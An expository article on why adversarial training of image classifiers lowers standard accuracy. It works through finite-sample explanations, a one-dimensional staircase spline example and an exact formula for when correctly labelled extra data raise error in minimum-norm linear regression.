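# Robustness–accuracy trade-offs that arise only from finite training samples

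## What robust training is and why it might cost accuracy

Machine-learning models that classify images almost perfectly can fail when someone changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which alters each training example in the way that most harms the current model and then trains the model on the altered copy. The defence works to a degree, but the resulting models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than models trained in the usual way. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether more training data would remove this loss of accuracy.

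An early measurement comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a wide neural network on it and let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on unaltered test images, and adversarial training gave 87.3%. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training raised test accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, and that both models had 100% accuracy on the unaltered training images. The adversarially trained network also had 100% accuracy on its training images under attack. The drop of about eight points in ordinary accuracy therefore appeared only on images outside the training set.

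Both numbers have improved since, but a gap remains. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. At the same perturbation size, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison reaches 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. The CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary model of the same or similar architecture were, on average, 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered images than their counterparts.

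### The two errors and the training method

Let x be an input, y its correct output and f a predictor. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one in classification, and (f(x) − y)² in regression. Pairs (x, y) come from a distribution that the learner sees only through examples. The standard error of f is its expected loss on a fresh pair:

S(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

With squared loss the usual name is standard risk. The robust error is the expected loss after an adversary has replaced x by the worst available substitute:

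R(f) = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

Here B(x) is the perturbation set, the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. For images, it is usually a ball of radius ε. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it contains every image in which each colour value differs from the original's by at most 8. Standard and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding classification errors.

Because B(x) includes x itself, R(f) is never smaller than S(f). *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference the boundary error, which is the probability that f labels x correctly but a permitted perturbation can carry x across f's decision boundary.

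Adversarial training replaces the expectation in R(f) with an average over the n training examples and looks for the predictor that minimises

(1/n) × the sum over i of [ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, moves each colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. They took seven steps of size 2 per training image before updating the network's weights on the result, and used twenty steps for testing. A better attack might fool the network more often, so the 45.8% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

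All of this assumes that the original label is still correct for the altered image. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, call a perturbation consistent if it leaves the distribution of the correct output unchanged, so that P(y | x′) = P(y | x) for every x′ in B(x). This is an idealisation for photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated from a small study with human subjects that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at this ε no longer fit their labels.

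The drop in standard accuracy is surprising if perturbations are consistent, because every altered copy is then another correctly labeled example, which should help. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with harmless variations of its examples. On that view, adversarial training should raise standard accuracy.

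### Three explanations

The most pessimistic explanation is that the two goals conflict in the data themselves, so that no predictor does well on both. Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a case. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time. Each of d further features is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small, say 3/√d. Each of these weak features alone barely predicts y, but the sign of their average matches y more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by up to 2η can change the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features of an attacked example the same distribution as those of the other class.

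In clean data, inputs with x₁ = +1 and weak features drawn around −η belong to class −1 and arise in the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong. Under attack, such inputs belong to class +1 and arise in the 95% of cases where x₁ is right. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, so any accuracy it gains on the rare group means losing 19 times as much on the common one. A classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 19% when standard accuracy is 99%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. The bound applies to every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution, so more data cannot raise it.

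Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, with the label alternating from stripe to stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes has a standard error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, because a shift of ε moves any point into a neighbouring stripe. For a classifier that always gives the same answer, both errors are 50%. More recently, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can still lower standard accuracy in the limit of infinite data.

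The perturbations in the constructions of Tsipras and Zhang are not consistent, because they change which label is most likely. Photographs may be different. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual ε is 0.031. If the classes as a whole are that far apart, a rule that assigns an image to the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust. But the measurement covers only the images in the data set, and the rule requires knowing where each class lies. The finding therefore makes a good predictor plausible but does not provide a way to learn one.

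Human vision is the other standard evidence that a predictor can be both robust and accurate, since people easily recognise slightly altered pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues rely on this evidence in their 2020 paper. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision does not prove that a robust predictor could keep the last few points of accuracy.

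Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, accepts that a good predictor exists and attributes the trade-off to the model class, the set of predictors from which training can choose. In the paper's simplest example, each of d coordinates equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the adversary may move each coordinate by ½. The sign of the coordinates' sum is a linear classifier whose standard error shrinks exponentially as d grows. But the sum favors the correct label by only about 0.02d on average, and the adversary can shift it by d/2. Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear classifier stays above some positive constant. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding would undo the attack, but no linear classifier can round. A learner restricted to linear classifiers therefore faces the trade-off however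 many examples it has.

Some evidence from networks supports this. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack could collapse into predicting one class for every input, while larger ones were both more accurate and more robust. However, Raghunathan and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, infer from the 100% training accuracy under attack that the networks in use are expressive enough. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a network can fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images robustly and still be too small to represent the right answer everywhere. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, also fitted CIFAR-10 robustly, using networks built to have provable robustness, and they conclude only that capacity suffices for the present amount of training data.

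Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied the opposite extreme, where the learner may draw any decision boundary. Under regularity conditions on the data, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times ε of the boundary of the best standard classifier, or within a constant times √ε if the latter has corners. The result bounds the distance between boundaries rather than the difference in error rates, but it suggests that a weak adversary creates little conflict between robustness and accuracy once the model class is rich enough. The guarantee carries over to finite samples when n exceeds roughly ε^(−Cd), where d is the input dimension and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, and no data set is close to the required size.

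The remaining explanation is a shortage of data. The model class contains a predictor that is both accurate and robust, and robust training would find it with enough examples, but there are too few. In a construction by Prach and Lampert, each input has d − 1 coordinates that are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary fixed table assigns a label to each of the 2^(d−1) combinations. A final coordinate equals the label times a tiny number δ. A standard learner can predict the label perfectly from the sign of the final coordinate. An adversary with budget δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the table, and it can only guess on combinations absent from its training set. When d is only slightly larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of training examples, n, the robust accuracy of any learner averages below 51%.

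Their theorem concerns robust accuracy rather than the standard accuracy discussed here. But a learner that ignores the last coordinate for robustness also guesses on unperturbed inputs, so its standard accuracy falls too. If d is fixed and n grows, the training set eventually contains every combination and this drop disappears. Under the other two explanations, a conflict in the data or a model class that is too small, the trade-off persists even with unlimited data.

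Measurements on real networks are consistent with the data explanation. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images and 83.51% of its test images correctly, compared with 100% and 93.81% for an ordinary network. But Raghunathan and colleagues noted in 2019 that this kind of poor generalisation could also come from how gradient descent behaves on the robust objective. To rule out optimisation as the cause, they studied a problem with a convex loss, where training reliably reaches the minimum.

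### An optimum shared by both objectives

A short argument from the appendix of the 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues shows when unlimited data would end the trade-off. Suppose f⋆ has the lowest standard error of all predictors and is constant on every perturbation set, so that f⋆(x′) = f⋆(x) for all x′ in B(x). Then for any predictor f

R(f) ≥ S(f) ≥ S(f⋆) = R(f⋆)

The first inequality holds because the adversary can leave x unchanged. The second holds because f⋆ minimises the standard error. The equality holds because the adversary cannot change the output of f⋆ and so cannot change its loss. Hence f⋆ also minimises the robust error.

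If some other f also minimises the robust error, then R(f) = R(f⋆), so every term in the same chain is equal and S(f) = S(f⋆). A learner that minimised the true robust error would therefore lose no standard accuracy. Minimising the standard error does not guarantee the lowest robust error, because a predictor can have the lowest standard error and still behave badly on perturbed inputs that almost never occur naturally.

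For squared loss, f⋆(x) is the mean of y given x. Consistent perturbations leave that mean unchanged, so f⋆ is automatically constant across B(x). Classification requires only that the most likely label stay the same across B(x), even if its probability changes. The learner's model class must also contain f⋆. The condition that f⋆ is constant fails in Tsipras and Zhang, and the condition that the class contains a good robust predictor fails in Nakkiran.

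### What a finite sample changes

The chain of inequalities compares expectations over the whole distribution, but training minimises an average over n examples. If the outputs carry no noise, f⋆ fits every example and every perturbed copy perfectly, but many other predictors may do so too. This is normal for an overparameterised model, one with more adjustable parameters than training examples. Such a model can usually interpolate, meaning that it fits its training data exactly. All perfect fits have the same training loss, so the choice among them depends on something else, such as a preference for smooth functions or for the smallest parameter vector.

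Robust training gives the model more correct points to fit, which rule out some wrong predictors. The learner then applies its tie-breaking preference to the predictors that remain, and the one it chooses can be further from f⋆ on typical inputs than the one it would have chosen without the extra points. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover how a learner chooses among predictors that fit equally well.

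A rough gauge of how much room the tie-breaking has is the sampling ratio n/p, the number of training examples divided by the number of parameters. A linear model with a ratio below 1 can in general match any set of outputs exactly, noise included. Above 1 it generally cannot match noisy ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained have between 6 and 316 million parameters, so on the original images alone the ratio would be below 0.01. (They added millions of synthetic images.)

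The meaning of "unlimited data" also depends on the ratio n/p. If p is fixed, n/p goes to infinity as n grows. Much high-dimensional theory instead lets n and p grow together at a fixed ratio, so the data stay scarce relative to the number of unknowns however large n becomes. A loss of accuracy that persists at a fixed ratio may still vanish as the ratio rises.

The test for any particular case is then to train one predictor robustly and one in the standard way on the same n examples, and to follow the difference

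gap(n) = S(robustly trained predictor) − S(standardly trained predictor)

as n grows with the problem held fixed. If the gap is positive at some sample sizes and tends to zero, the case is a finite-sample trade-off. If it stays above some positive number, the trade-off is persistent. The gap need not shrink steadily, and it can turn negative, in which case robust training improves standard accuracy. Where the distribution is known, mathematics can often settle the limit. For image networks there are only measurements at particular values of n, and a gap that narrows over the measured range could still level off above zero.

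## Fitting a staircase: a one-dimensional example

The convex problem that Raghunathan and colleagues studied in 2019 has one input and one output, so it can be shown fully on a graph. The model class contains the correct predictor, which is also robust, yet robust training produces a less accurate model than standard training when there are few training examples.

### The construction

Most inputs are integers from 0 to s − 1, where s is the number of stairs. To draw an input, pick an integer k at random, then keep it with probability 1 − δ or move it to k − ε or k + ε, with probability δ/2 each. Here δ is small and ε is less than ½. The output is

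y = m × round(x) + σ × noise

where round(x) is the nearest integer to x, the slope m lies between 0 and 1, and the noise is standard Gaussian. With m = 1 the target is a staircase. It equals k at the three points k − ε, k and k + ε, and k + 1 at the next three.

Those three points are also the perturbation set of any input on stair k. The perturbations are therefore consistent, and by the earlier argument, standard and robust training would produce the same staircase with unlimited data.

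The first five integers each have weight 1/5 and each later one has weight 0.01, before rescaling to make the total 1. With ten stairs, the first five together receive about 95% of the probability and each of the others just under 1%. Raghunathan and colleagues chose these weights to exaggerate the difference between the two methods in small samples.

The learner fits a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials joined smoothly at points called knots. There is a knot at every possible input, so some spline passes through the whole staircase. Standard training minimises

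sum over i of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ × ∫ f″(t)² dt

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends, and λ controls how heavily bending is penalized. A straight line has zero second derivative, so it incurs no penalty. Robust training uses the same penalty but replaces each squared error with the largest squared error over the perturbation set of xᵢ.

### Why the straight line predicts better

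The staircase with m = 1 coincides with the line f(x) = x at the integers. A small sample consists almost entirely of integers, so standard training can fit it with this line at no penalty. The line is also correct at every integer missing from the sample, and is off by ε only at the rare points k ± ε. Its standard error, excluding unavoidable label noise, is therefore δε², or about 0.0006 when δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25.

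Under the robust objective, the same line has an error of ε on every training example. A curve that removes this error must have the same height at k − ε, k and k + ε, then climb to the next stair. Beyond the last sampled stair, the curve no longer has to climb to fit the data. Its smoothest continuation is a straight line with the slope it had at the end of that stair, which is close to zero.

Suppose there are ten stairs, the sample covers only 0 to 4, and the curve is level from 4 onwards. The curve is then too low by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the integers 5 to 9. The squared errors add up to 55, and each of these integers has a probability just under 1%, so the standard error, which is measured on unperturbed inputs, is about 0.52. This is more than 800 times the error of the straight line.

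### The simulations

Raghunathan and colleagues simulated both methods over a range of sample sizes. At each size they searched a grid of values of λ and chose the one that gave each method the lowest standard test error. Robust training had higher test error than standard training when samples were small. With 40 examples, standard training produced nearly a straight line, while robust training produced a staircase that was inaccurate outside the well-sampled region. The gap in test error shrank as the sample grew and eventually included every integer. With 25,000 examples, the robust curve was close to the target.

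As the sample grew, robust training eventually had the lower error. Once a stair appears in the sample, robust training also fits the two points beside it, whereas standard training fits those rare points only after they are sampled. Both methods converge to the staircase, so this advantage must also disappear. The difference gap(n) defined earlier therefore starts positive, becomes negative and tends to zero, so the staircase is an example of a finite-sample trade-off.

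Failed optimisation cannot explain the early loss, because the robust objective is convex and so has no local minimum worse than the global one. The spline's value at any point is linear in its parameters, so each squared error is convex in them. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, and so is the bending penalty. The solver found the curve that minimises the objective, and that curve had lower robust error than the standard one at every sample size, on both training and test data. Convexity rules out failed optimisation only in this example, since the robust objective of a neural network is not convex.

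Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in small samples when they added randomly chosen perturbations to the training data, so searching for the worst point in each perturbation set is not essential either.

### A flat target reverses the effect

When m = 0, the staircase becomes a horizontal line at zero. In this case, robust training had lower standard error than standard training throughout the simulations.

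Standard training can fit noisy labels with a sloping line, because a penalty on bending does not penalize slope. A small error in the slope becomes a large error far from the data. Robust training penalizes slope because a line with slope b that misses a label by r at the integer itself has a worst error of |r| + |b|ε over the perturbation set. A flatter line therefore has a smaller robust loss unless the steeper line fits the labels well enough to offset this penalty.

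In the extreme case, the fit is a horizontal line at the average of the labels, and averaging cancels much of the noise. If the sample is spread evenly over the integers 0 to 4, the expected squared error at input 9 is 25.5 times as large for an ordinary fitted line as for the horizontal line. Raghunathan and colleagues note that without noise, both methods recover the zero function and robust training neither helps nor hurts. The harm at m = 1 occurs even without noise, because it comes from the shape of the target.

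### One correct point can spoil the extrapolation

In the simulations at m = 1, the size of the measured gap depends on how heavy a penalty λ the grid search allowed. A very heavy penalty would make robust training fit a straight line too, and without label noise it would be the same line that standard training fits.

In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues removed λ by requiring the curve to fit its training data exactly, as the image networks described earlier do. The fitted curve is the spline with the smallest bending penalty that meets this requirement, called the minimum-norm interpolant. The standard estimator fits only the original data, while the augmented estimator also fits correctly labelled perturbed copies. Simulations with 22 to 1,000 examples again showed a gap that shrank as the sample grew.

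The 2020 version also perturbs inputs in only one direction, from k to k + ε, and the correct output at both points is k. In one example there are ten stairs, ε is ½, and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, without noise. The standard estimator is the line f(x) = x. Raghunathan and colleagues then added one point at a time. Adding another integer changed nothing, because it already lay on the line. Adding a point at 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 raised the standard error sharply, although its label was correct.

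Solving for the smoothest curve through the data gives the following extrapolations. The correct output at input 9 is 9.

| Extra training point | Slope beyond the last training point | Prediction at input 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Input 2.5, output 2 | 0.45 | 6.3 |
| Input 3.5, output 3 | 2.57 | 16.9 |
| Input 4.5, output 4 | −0.18 | 3.2 |

The extra point at 4.5 makes the curve level off at the edge of the data and then drift slightly downwards. The point at 3.5 instead pulls the curve below the line, so the curve must climb steeply to reach 4 at input 4, and it continues at that slope. Extra points at 0.5 and 1.5 do little damage because the disturbance dies out over the training points that follow.

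Raghunathan and colleagues explain this as a conflict between local and global structure. Sharp bends incur a large penalty, so the smoothest curve through a point that looks misplaced fits it partly by changing its overall shape. An error in the overall shape affects many test inputs, while capturing the small step helps at only a few. The same conflict can arise in linear regression generally, where the exact condition for harm depends on how the penalty relates to the input distribution.

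### How large the harm can become

The 2020 paper also proves that the ratio between the two errors has no upper limit. The theorem uses an even number of stairs s and a training set whose size n grows in proportion to s. The lower half of the integers shares probability 1 − γ equally, and the upper half shares γ = c/s, for a constant c < 1. An input moves from its integer k to a random point between k and k + ε with probability δ, which is roughly 1/s⁸. The augmented estimator must equal k on the whole interval from k to k + ε for every stair k in the sample.

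Under these conditions there is a constant C > 0 such that, for large s,

S(augmented estimator) / S(standard estimator) ≥ C × s²

Both errors are averages over random training sets. The proof bounds the augmented error from below and the standard error from above. For simplicity, let n = s.

The probability that the sample contains nothing from the upper half is at least 1 − nγ = 1 − c. In that case the last sampled stair is at most s/2 − 1. The augmented curve is level there, and its smoothest continuation stays level, so its errors on the upper half are at least 1, 2, …, s/2. Their squares average at least (s + 1)(s + 2)/12. Multiplying this by γ = c/s, the probability that a test input comes from the upper half, and by 1 − c gives an error that grows in proportion to s.

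If every training input is an integer, the standard estimator is the correct straight line. Its error is then at most δε². The probability that at least one training input is not an integer is about nδ, or 1/s⁷. In that case the squared error grows no faster than s⁶, because a cubic grows no faster than the cube of its input. This case therefore adds at most a constant multiple of 1/s to the average error. Dividing an error of order s by one of order 1/s gives the s² in the theorem.

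The theorem changes the problem as n grows. The staircase gets longer while its upper half gets rarer, and the expected number of training examples from the upper half stays at c, below one. If s and γ are fixed instead, a growing sample eventually covers every stair and the extrapolation error disappears, so the theorem does not describe a persistent trade-off.

### Dependence on the inputs and the penalty

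The example therefore needs a region that matters at test time but rarely appears in training. The perturbed points must also be rare. If half of all inputs lay at k ± ε, the straight line would have a substantial standard error, and standard training would soon learn the steps too.

A result for more evenly spread inputs shows how much this matters. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, assume that the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants everywhere on a d-dimensional cube, so that a growing sample leaves no region empty. They also assume a smooth target, with β measuring roughly how many derivatives it has. For squared loss without the label noise, the best guarantee on the robust error that any method can give over all such problems is of order

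r^(2 × min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where r is the size of the largest perturbation. The second term is the best possible rate for standard error. When r is small enough for that term to dominate, a single estimator achieves the best rate for both errors, since standard error never exceeds robust error. Peng and Yang prove this for an estimator that fits separate polynomials in small regions, not for adversarial training, and a rate ignores constant factors. Adversarial training could still cost accuracy at a particular sample size, but a small perturbation does not by itself make accurate prediction need more data.

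The choice of penalty matters just as much. Suppose the learner minimised the first derivative, ∫ f′(t)² dt, instead of the second. With training inputs 0 to 4, the standard curve would already be flat beyond 4, and adding the point at 4.5 would not change its prediction at any later integer. The extra point would do no harm there only because standard training would extrapolate just as badly without it. The trade-off in the original example arises because a preference for straight lines happens to suit the integers but not the steps.

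Preferences other than smoothness can also cause this. In the 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues also give an example in which a linear model fits its data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In one instance, the three possible inputs are (1.5, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1.5) and (1.5, 0, 1), and the true weights are all 1, so the correct output is always 2.5. A model trained on only the first input puts all its weight on the first coordinate, which also gives the right answer for the third input. The second input is a consistent perturbation of the first. Adding it to the training data moves all the weight to the second coordinate, and the prediction for the third input falls from 2.5 to 0. Standard error rises if the third input is more common than the second.

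## Linear regression in which correct extra data raise the error

A spline's value at any input is a weighted sum of fixed functions of that input, so fitting one to the staircase is a form of linear regression. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed linear regression in general and derived an exact formula for when correctly labelled extra data raise the standard error.

### The model and its two estimators

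Each input x is a vector of d numbers, and its output is y = xᵀθ*, the sum of those numbers weighted by an unknown parameter vector θ*. There is no label noise. A learner with parameters θ predicts xᵀθ, so its standard error is

S(θ) = E[(xᵀθ − xᵀθ*)²] = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*)

The population covariance Σ = E[xxᵀ] contains the second moments of the inputs and determines how much an error in each direction of parameter space adds to the standard error. If Σ is diagonal, the standard error is the sum of the squared errors in the coordinates of θ, each multiplied by the matching diagonal entry.

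As in the spline example, the standard estimator fits only the original data, and the augmented estimator also fits the perturbed copies. Each is now the vector with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit its data exactly. One reason for this choice is that gradient descent started at zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, as Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021) note in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*.

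The true vector θ* has zero standard error and zero robust error, so any harm from the extra data must come from how the learner chooses among the vectors that fit the training data.

### A three-dimensional example

This example is a numerical version of one from Raghunathan and colleagues. It has θ* = (1, 0, 1) and a single training input, (0, 0, 1), whose output is 1. The adversary may replace this input with (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, so the perturbation is consistent. Σ is diagonal with entries 1, 9 and λ₃. The value of λ₃ does not matter because both estimators estimate the third coordinate correctly.

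The standard estimator must have 1 as its third coordinate, and its norm is smallest when the other two are zero. This estimator, (0, 0, 1), is wrong only in the first coordinate, by 1, and its standard error is 1.

The augmented estimator must also satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and splitting that total equally gives the smallest norm, so the estimate is (½, ½, 1). The error in the first coordinate is halved, but the second coordinate, which was correct before, is now off by ½. The standard error is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5.

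The extra point does improve robustness. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the adversary may add c(1, 1, −1) to any input, for any c between −1 and 1. This changes neither the correct output nor the augmented estimator's prediction, so that estimator's robust error equals its standard error, 2.5. The standard estimator's robust error is about 3.6. Fitting the extra point has therefore lowered robust error and raised standard error, even though some parameter vector has zero error of both kinds.

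The outcome depends on the second diagonal entry of Σ and on θ*:

| True parameters θ* | Second entry of Σ | Standard estimator's error | Augmented estimator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 9 | 9 | 2.5 |

The training data in the last row are the same as in the other rows, because (0, 1, 1) also gives an output of 1 at both points. Both estimators are therefore unchanged, but here the extra point removes most of the error. The training data alone don't determine whether fitting the perturbation will lower or raise the error.

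### An exact formula for the change in error

The data determine θ* completely in the directions that the inputs span. In every direction orthogonal to them, the minimum-norm rule sets the estimate to zero. Let P be the projection onto the directions orthogonal to all the original inputs, and Q the projection onto the directions orthogonal to all the original and extra inputs. Then

θ* − standard estimator = Pθ*

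θ* − augmented estimator = Qθ*

Adding data can only shrink the set of unseen directions, so Pθ* splits into two orthogonal parts:

w = Qθ*, the part of θ* that remains unseen

v = Pθ* − Qθ*, the part that the extra data reveal

The standard estimator's error is (v + w)ᵀΣ(v + w), and the augmented estimator's error is wᵀΣw. Subtracting the second from the first gives the main theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues:

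S(standard estimator) − S(augmented estimator) = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

A negative value means that the extra data raised the error. The first term, which is never negative, measures the benefit of learning v. The second can have either sign. It equals twice the average of (xᵀw)(xᵀv) over test inputs, where xᵀv and xᵀw are the two parts of the standard estimator's prediction error. If these parts tend to have opposite signs, they partly cancel. The extra data remove xᵀv, which leaves nothing to offset xᵀw.

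In the example, Pθ* = (1, 0, 0), v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0). On an input x, the two parts of the error are (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2. Because x₂ is typically three times as large as x₁, these parts are close to x₂/2 and −x₂/2 and nearly cancel. The formula gives vᵀΣv = 2.5 and 2wᵀΣv = −4, for a total of −1.5, which matches the rise in error from 1 to 2.5. If Σ is the identity matrix, the terms are 0.5 and 0, and the error falls from 1 to 0.5.

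### When extra data are safe

Raghunathan and colleagues derive three conditions, each sufficient to rule out harm from the extra data. In the simplest, Σ is a multiple of the identity. Since v and w are orthogonal, wᵀΣv is then zero and only the benefit remains. The standard error then weights all directions in the same proportions as the norm that the learner minimises.

The harm also disappears if the original and extra inputs together span the whole space, because then w = 0 and the augmented estimator equals θ*. The harm therefore cannot persist with unlimited data when d is fixed. In the example, a second, randomly drawn training input almost always gives the augmented estimator three independent equations, enough to recover θ*, while the standard estimator has only two. Augmentation then lowers the error. With a third such input, both estimators recover θ* and have the same error.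 As in the staircase example, augmentation first raises the error, then lowers it, and finally makes no difference as the sample grows.

The third condition is that, when there is a single extra point, its component orthogonal to the original inputs must be an eigenvector of Σ. Then Σv is a multiple of v, and wᵀΣv is again zero. In the example, Σ maps (1, 1, 0) to (1, 9, 0), so the condition fails. The perturbation (1, 0, 0) is also consistent and satisfies the condition, so adding that point instead would recover θ* exactly.

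The main text of the 2020 paper states this condition for the extra input itself, but the appendix proves it for the input's orthogonal component. This difference can affect the result. Suppose θ* = (3, 2, −2), the training input is (1, 1, 1) and Σ is diagonal with entries 1, 9 and 1. The extra input (1, 0, 0) is an eigenvector of Σ and a consistent perturbation, since both inputs have an output of 3. The standard estimator is (1, 1, 1), with an error of 22, and the augmented estimator is (3, 0, 0), with an error of 40.

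If the orthogonal component mixes eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, the extra point raises the error for some θ*. How unequal the eigenvalues must be also depends on θ*. When the unseen part Pθ* is itself an eigenvector, no single extra point can raise the error as long as the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most twice the smallest. In the example, the two estimators have equal error when the second entry of Σ is 3 if the perturbation is (1, 1, 0), and when it is about 2.1, close to the limit of two, if the perturbation is (1, 3, 0).

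### The part played by the true parameters

A large increase in error also requires a true vector that is larger than the standard estimator. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that if augmentation raises the standard error by more than c, then

‖θ*‖² − ‖standard estimator‖² > γc

for some γ > 0 that depends on the original inputs, the extra inputs and Σ. A rough version of the result follows directly from the decomposition. The increase is at most wᵀΣw, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ times ‖w‖². And ‖w‖² is at most ‖v + w‖², which is exactly the difference in squared norms above. So γ can be one divided by the largest eigenvalue. The harm therefore occurs when the truth is more complex, as measured by the norm, than a simple vector that already fits the original data.

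Whether an extra point raises the error also depends on the direction of θ*. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have the same norm, but the same extra point raises the error when θ* is one of them and lowers it when θ* is the other. Augmentation reduces the average error over the two from 5 to 2.5.

More generally, the extra data cannot raise the average error if θ* has no preferred direction among the vectors for which the perturbations are consistent. In that case wᵀΣv averages to zero for every Σ, because v and w are projections of θ* onto orthogonal subspaces. This fits a result of Oravkin and Rebeschini, who derive the best interpolant among those that depend linearly on the outputs. Without noise, and with no preferred direction for θ*, their formula reduces to the minimum-norm interpolant for every Σ.

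Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the minimised norm and Σ. That mismatch is necessary, but whether it causes harm depends on the direction of θ*. In the example, the extra point raises the error because θ* is zero in the unseen direction where mistakes increase the error most, so the standard estimator, which defaults to zero, is already correct there.

### Local and global directions in a spline

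The staircase has the same structure. Raghunathan and colleagues apply the theorem to it by changing coordinates so that the spline's bending penalty becomes the ordinary squared norm. If a learner minimises θᵀMθ for some positive definite matrix M, replacing x by M^(−1/2)x and θ by M^(1/2)θ makes this conversion without changing any prediction.

In the new coordinates, the eigenvectors of Σ look like waves over the range of inputs. Slow waves describe the curve's global shape and have large eigenvalues. A slow wave bends little, so a small amount of norm produces a large change in the predictions. Fast waves describe local detail, such as individual steps, and have small eigenvalues. In the three-dimensional example, the second coordinate corresponds to a global direction and the first to a local one.

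To illustrate this, Raghunathan and colleagues take a training set with only the inputs 0 and 1. The standard estimator is a straight line, and its error is mostly local. An extra point at 1.5, close to the training data, has both a local and a global component, much as (1, 1, 0) has two components in the small example. Fitting it corrects some of the local error but introduces a global error that raises the test error by more than the correction lowers it. An extra point at 5 is almost entirely global and nearly perpendicular to the estimator's error, so adding it changes little.

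The change of coordinates turns Σ into M^(−1/2)ΣM^(−1/2), which is the identity when M = Σ. A learner that minimised θᵀΣθ would therefore never lose accuracy by fitting correct extra data. But Σ is unknown, and learners normally fix the norm before they see any data. Robust self-training gets information about Σ from unlabelled inputs.

### Minimising the sum of absolute weights

The theorem relies on orthogonal projections, so it does not cover the earlier example with inputs (1.5, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1.5) and (1.5, 0, 1), where the learner minimises the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising this norm favours weight vectors with few non-zero entries, but the true weights in that example are all 1.

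Augmentation can raise this learner's error even when errors in every direction are weighted equally. If the inputs had an identity covariance, with the same training point and perturbation, the standard estimator, (5/3, 0, 0), would have an error of about 2.4, and the augmented estimator, (0, 2.5, 0), would have an error of 4.25.

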